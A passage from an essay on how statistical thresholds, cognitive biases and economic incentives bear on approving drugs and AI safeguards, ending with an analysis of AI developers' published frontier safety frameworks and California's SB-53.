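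Some of the odd answers may come from the wording. People answering the survival question were told to speak only of the patients in the study, and a statistician could take that to mean "draw a conclusion using only this study's data". That misreading can't explain the answers about which drug to choose. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected that the drug question leaves out prices and side effects, but it was only about the chance of recovery.

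Replacing p-values with another measure of evidence can help to some extent, but someone who wants a yes or a no can turn any measure into one. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing researchers' degree of dichotomous thinking*, tested 139 researchers with p-values and with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They found "cliff effects", sudden drops in confidence as the evidence crosses a conventional line, more often with p-values. Gelman (2017), in *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem*, mostly blames the use of significance tests to "finesse real uncertainty".

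Teaching more statistics may not be enough either. Surveys of 839 academic psychologists found that 20% of those who taught statistics believed a p-value of 0.01 meant a 99% chance of repeating the result.

Critics of the 5% threshold also object that a result has to pass it before anybody considers earlier studies, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the data or the costs and benefits. For a safety mitigation this is the wrong order, because the costs and benefits determine how much evidence is needed.

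These are strong objections to p < 0.05 but weaker objections to rules in general. "Take the drug with the higher recovery rate" is also a rule, and anyone who followed it would have answered the drug question correctly. Another is "deploy the mitigation if its estimated net benefit is positive", which Claxton's reasoning and minimax regret both led to in the case of the pharmacist's check. To defend case-by-case judgement, a critic has to show that people judging freely do better than people following a sensible rule.

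### How people judge without one

Experiments on vaccination give some reason for doubt. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. Going by deaths alone, a parent should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people wanted a much safer one, and those who were reluctant would on average accept no more than about 5 deaths in 10,000. If the vaccine killed 6, their refusal would lead to four more deaths for every 10,000 children. Ritov and Baron attributed this to *omission bias*, a tendency to mind harm one causes more than equal or greater harm one allows.

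Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb did not find this general reluctance in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003). When the disease and the vaccine were equally dangerous, a clear majority of their participants chose to vaccinate. They argued that the way earlier researchers had collected answers made people look more reluctant than they were. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new experiments that again found omission bias, although some people leaned the other way. The bias seems to be real in some people and absent or reversed in others. Without a rule, a safety committee's decision about a shutdown system that occasionally causes an accident may therefore depend on who sits on the committee.

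Judgement after an accident can be worse. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 adults descriptions of lawsuits against companies. In some versions, a carmaker had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the deaths it would prevent, and decided against the improvement. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more severely if it had done this analysis, even when the analysis was sound. If the company had used a higher value for each life, they tended to award higher damages, perhaps because they had a larger number to start from.

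These people answered a questionnaire alone, without hearing lawyers or arguing with other jurors, so real juries may behave differently. Some of their anger is reasonable, since a company that knew of a danger and left it alone is more to blame than one that didn't know. But a company that expects such treatment has a reason not to look for dangers, or not to write down what it finds. A break-even analysis in its files could become the main evidence against it. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring the analysis and setting the value of a life it must use, so that the company can say it was obeying the law.

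### Making useless products unprofitable

The earlier example of a $10 million trial showed how a strict threshold can deter companies from submitting useless products. Tetenov gives the general rule in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016). If a trial costs C, approval is worth B, and the regulator approves a useless product with probability α, the company that makes it can expect to earn

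α × B − C.

This is zero or less when α is at most C/B. At that level, a company that knows its product is useless has no reason to pay for a trial, so the regulator never has to judge the product. A company with a good product will still come forward if its chance of passing is high enough to justify the cost of the trial.

By this reasoning, the right significance level depends on the company's costs and profits, not on how much harm a useless product would do. It can be much looser than usual. Tetenov put C/B at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, whereas the FDA normally requires a significance level of 2.5%.

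| What the company gains if it passes | Cost of the test | Highest α that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million from a drug | $10 million | 5% |
| $2 billion from a drug | $10 million | 0.5% |
| $200 million from releasing an AI model | $2 million, for expert red-teaming | 1% |
| $200 million from releasing an AI model | $1,000, for an automated test | 1 in 200,000 |

The figures in the table are invented, but the last row is a serious problem for AI. Drug trials deter the makers of useless drugs because they are expensive, but automated prompts cost almost nothing to run. As Kaur's figures showed, an unsafe model can easily pass a few hundred prompts by luck if its harmful responses are rare. A developer that failed could adjust the filter and try again the same afternoon. If it had to pay for a new $2 million red-team campaign each time, and a bad filter had a 1% chance of passing,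 the developer would gain nothing on average from repeated attempts.

The model also assumes that the company knows its product is useless. Often it doesn't. Suppose the maker of a drug thinks it has an even chance of working, and a working drug would pass 80% of the time. With a 5% level, a $10 million trial and $200 million at stake, the maker expects to gain

0.5 × 0.8 × 200 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 75

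million dollars, so it will run the trial. The threshold then has to do its ordinary job of telling good products from bad ones, and the regulator has to consider the losses from each error after all.

### When the developer tests its own safeguard

A developer that tests its own safeguard usually also decides what counts as passing. Tetenov's regulator commits to a significance level, whereas a developer can loosen its threshold when a profitable release depends on the result. The argument therefore supports a threshold that somebody else sets and enforces. Liability would also help. If releasing a model with a bad filter would cost the developer $300 million on average in damages, it wouldn't want the filter to pass by luck, even if it stood to gain $200 million from the release. Liability does less to prevent the worst failures, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

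Now suppose the model is already in service and the developer is considering adding a safeguard. It costs $1 million a year and prevents an expected annual loss of $5 million, of which the developer would bear a tenth and others the rest. Installing it would gain society $4 million a year but lose the developer $0.5 million, so the developer has a financial incentive to see the safeguard fail its test. If the rule requires a safeguard to show a statistically significant benefit before it is installed, a developer that runs a small trial with 30% power has a 70% chance of a result that lets it leave out a safeguard that works.

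So in this case a strict threshold strengthens the developer's bias instead of restraining it. The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs, and require the safeguard unless the developer can show that it isn't worth having. Tetenov's formula then applies again. Escaping the requirement for four years would be worth $2 million to the developer. If the trial costs $0.2 million, a developer that knows its safeguard is useful won't challenge the requirement as long as the chance of a wrongful exemption is at most 10%.

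This rule will leave some useless safeguards in place, because tests can seldom show that a safeguard has no effect on a very rare failure. That is tolerable for a filter that imposes little burden, but the rule would be a poor one for a filter that refused 44% of all requests, as Anthropic's prototype did.

### What AI developers have written down

Most large AI developers have published safety rules for themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 sets of these rules in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades measure what companies promise, which may be more or less than what they do,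 and the graders had to use their own judgement.

Stelling and colleagues think a developer should state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then say which test result would signal danger and how well its safeguards must perform if that result appears. All 12 developers assessed scored below 25% on defining their tolerance for risk. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

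Some frameworks did give figures. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests before release. Outsiders can check this rule. If the model answered none of 59 independent restricted requests, that would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. But the rule only limits how often the model answers, and the framework would need a further argument to connect that rate with the chance of a disaster. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times against a model that answered 1 in 20 requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

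OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards to reduce the risk of such harm sufficiently, but what counts as sufficient remains a matter of judgement. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That is also a judgement, made by the company that pays for the delay.

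These policies mostly discuss cost in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that developers balance reducing risk against keeping a model's useful abilities. It says that whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on factors such as how the company deploys the model and "the broader risk landscape". It gives no disproportion factor or break-even figure for striking that balance.

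Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measured their own risk against that of other companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic went further when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

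There is a fair argument for judging a release against the models already available. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, holding yours back prevents very little harm, and a careful company that stops may leave the market to careless ones. But every developer can use this argument, and each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new release carries 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available, the accepted risk more than doubles after eight releases, although no single step was large. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a company that kept to one alone might lose customers without making anyone safer, which is a reason for governments to set the limit for all developers.

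The law currently gives developers little reason to be precise. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. A promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to break than a promise to stop 99% of staged attacks. The fine is also small compared with the cost of delay. In the earlier example of a training pause, a week's delay costs $50 million, so $1 million is the cost of about three and a half hours.

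Developers have a reasonable excuse for some of the vagueness, because a number chosen today may measure the wrong thing in a year. They can keep some flexibility by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer that must write one before it resumes training has to list the ways its monitoring could fail and explain why each is unlikely, and a reviewer can challenge any step. The reviewer matters more than the format, but seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and many of the policies leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. If a developer let somebody outside the product team grant exceptions to a numerical limit, and published each exception with its reasons, it could change a bad limit but couldn't do so quietly just before a launch.
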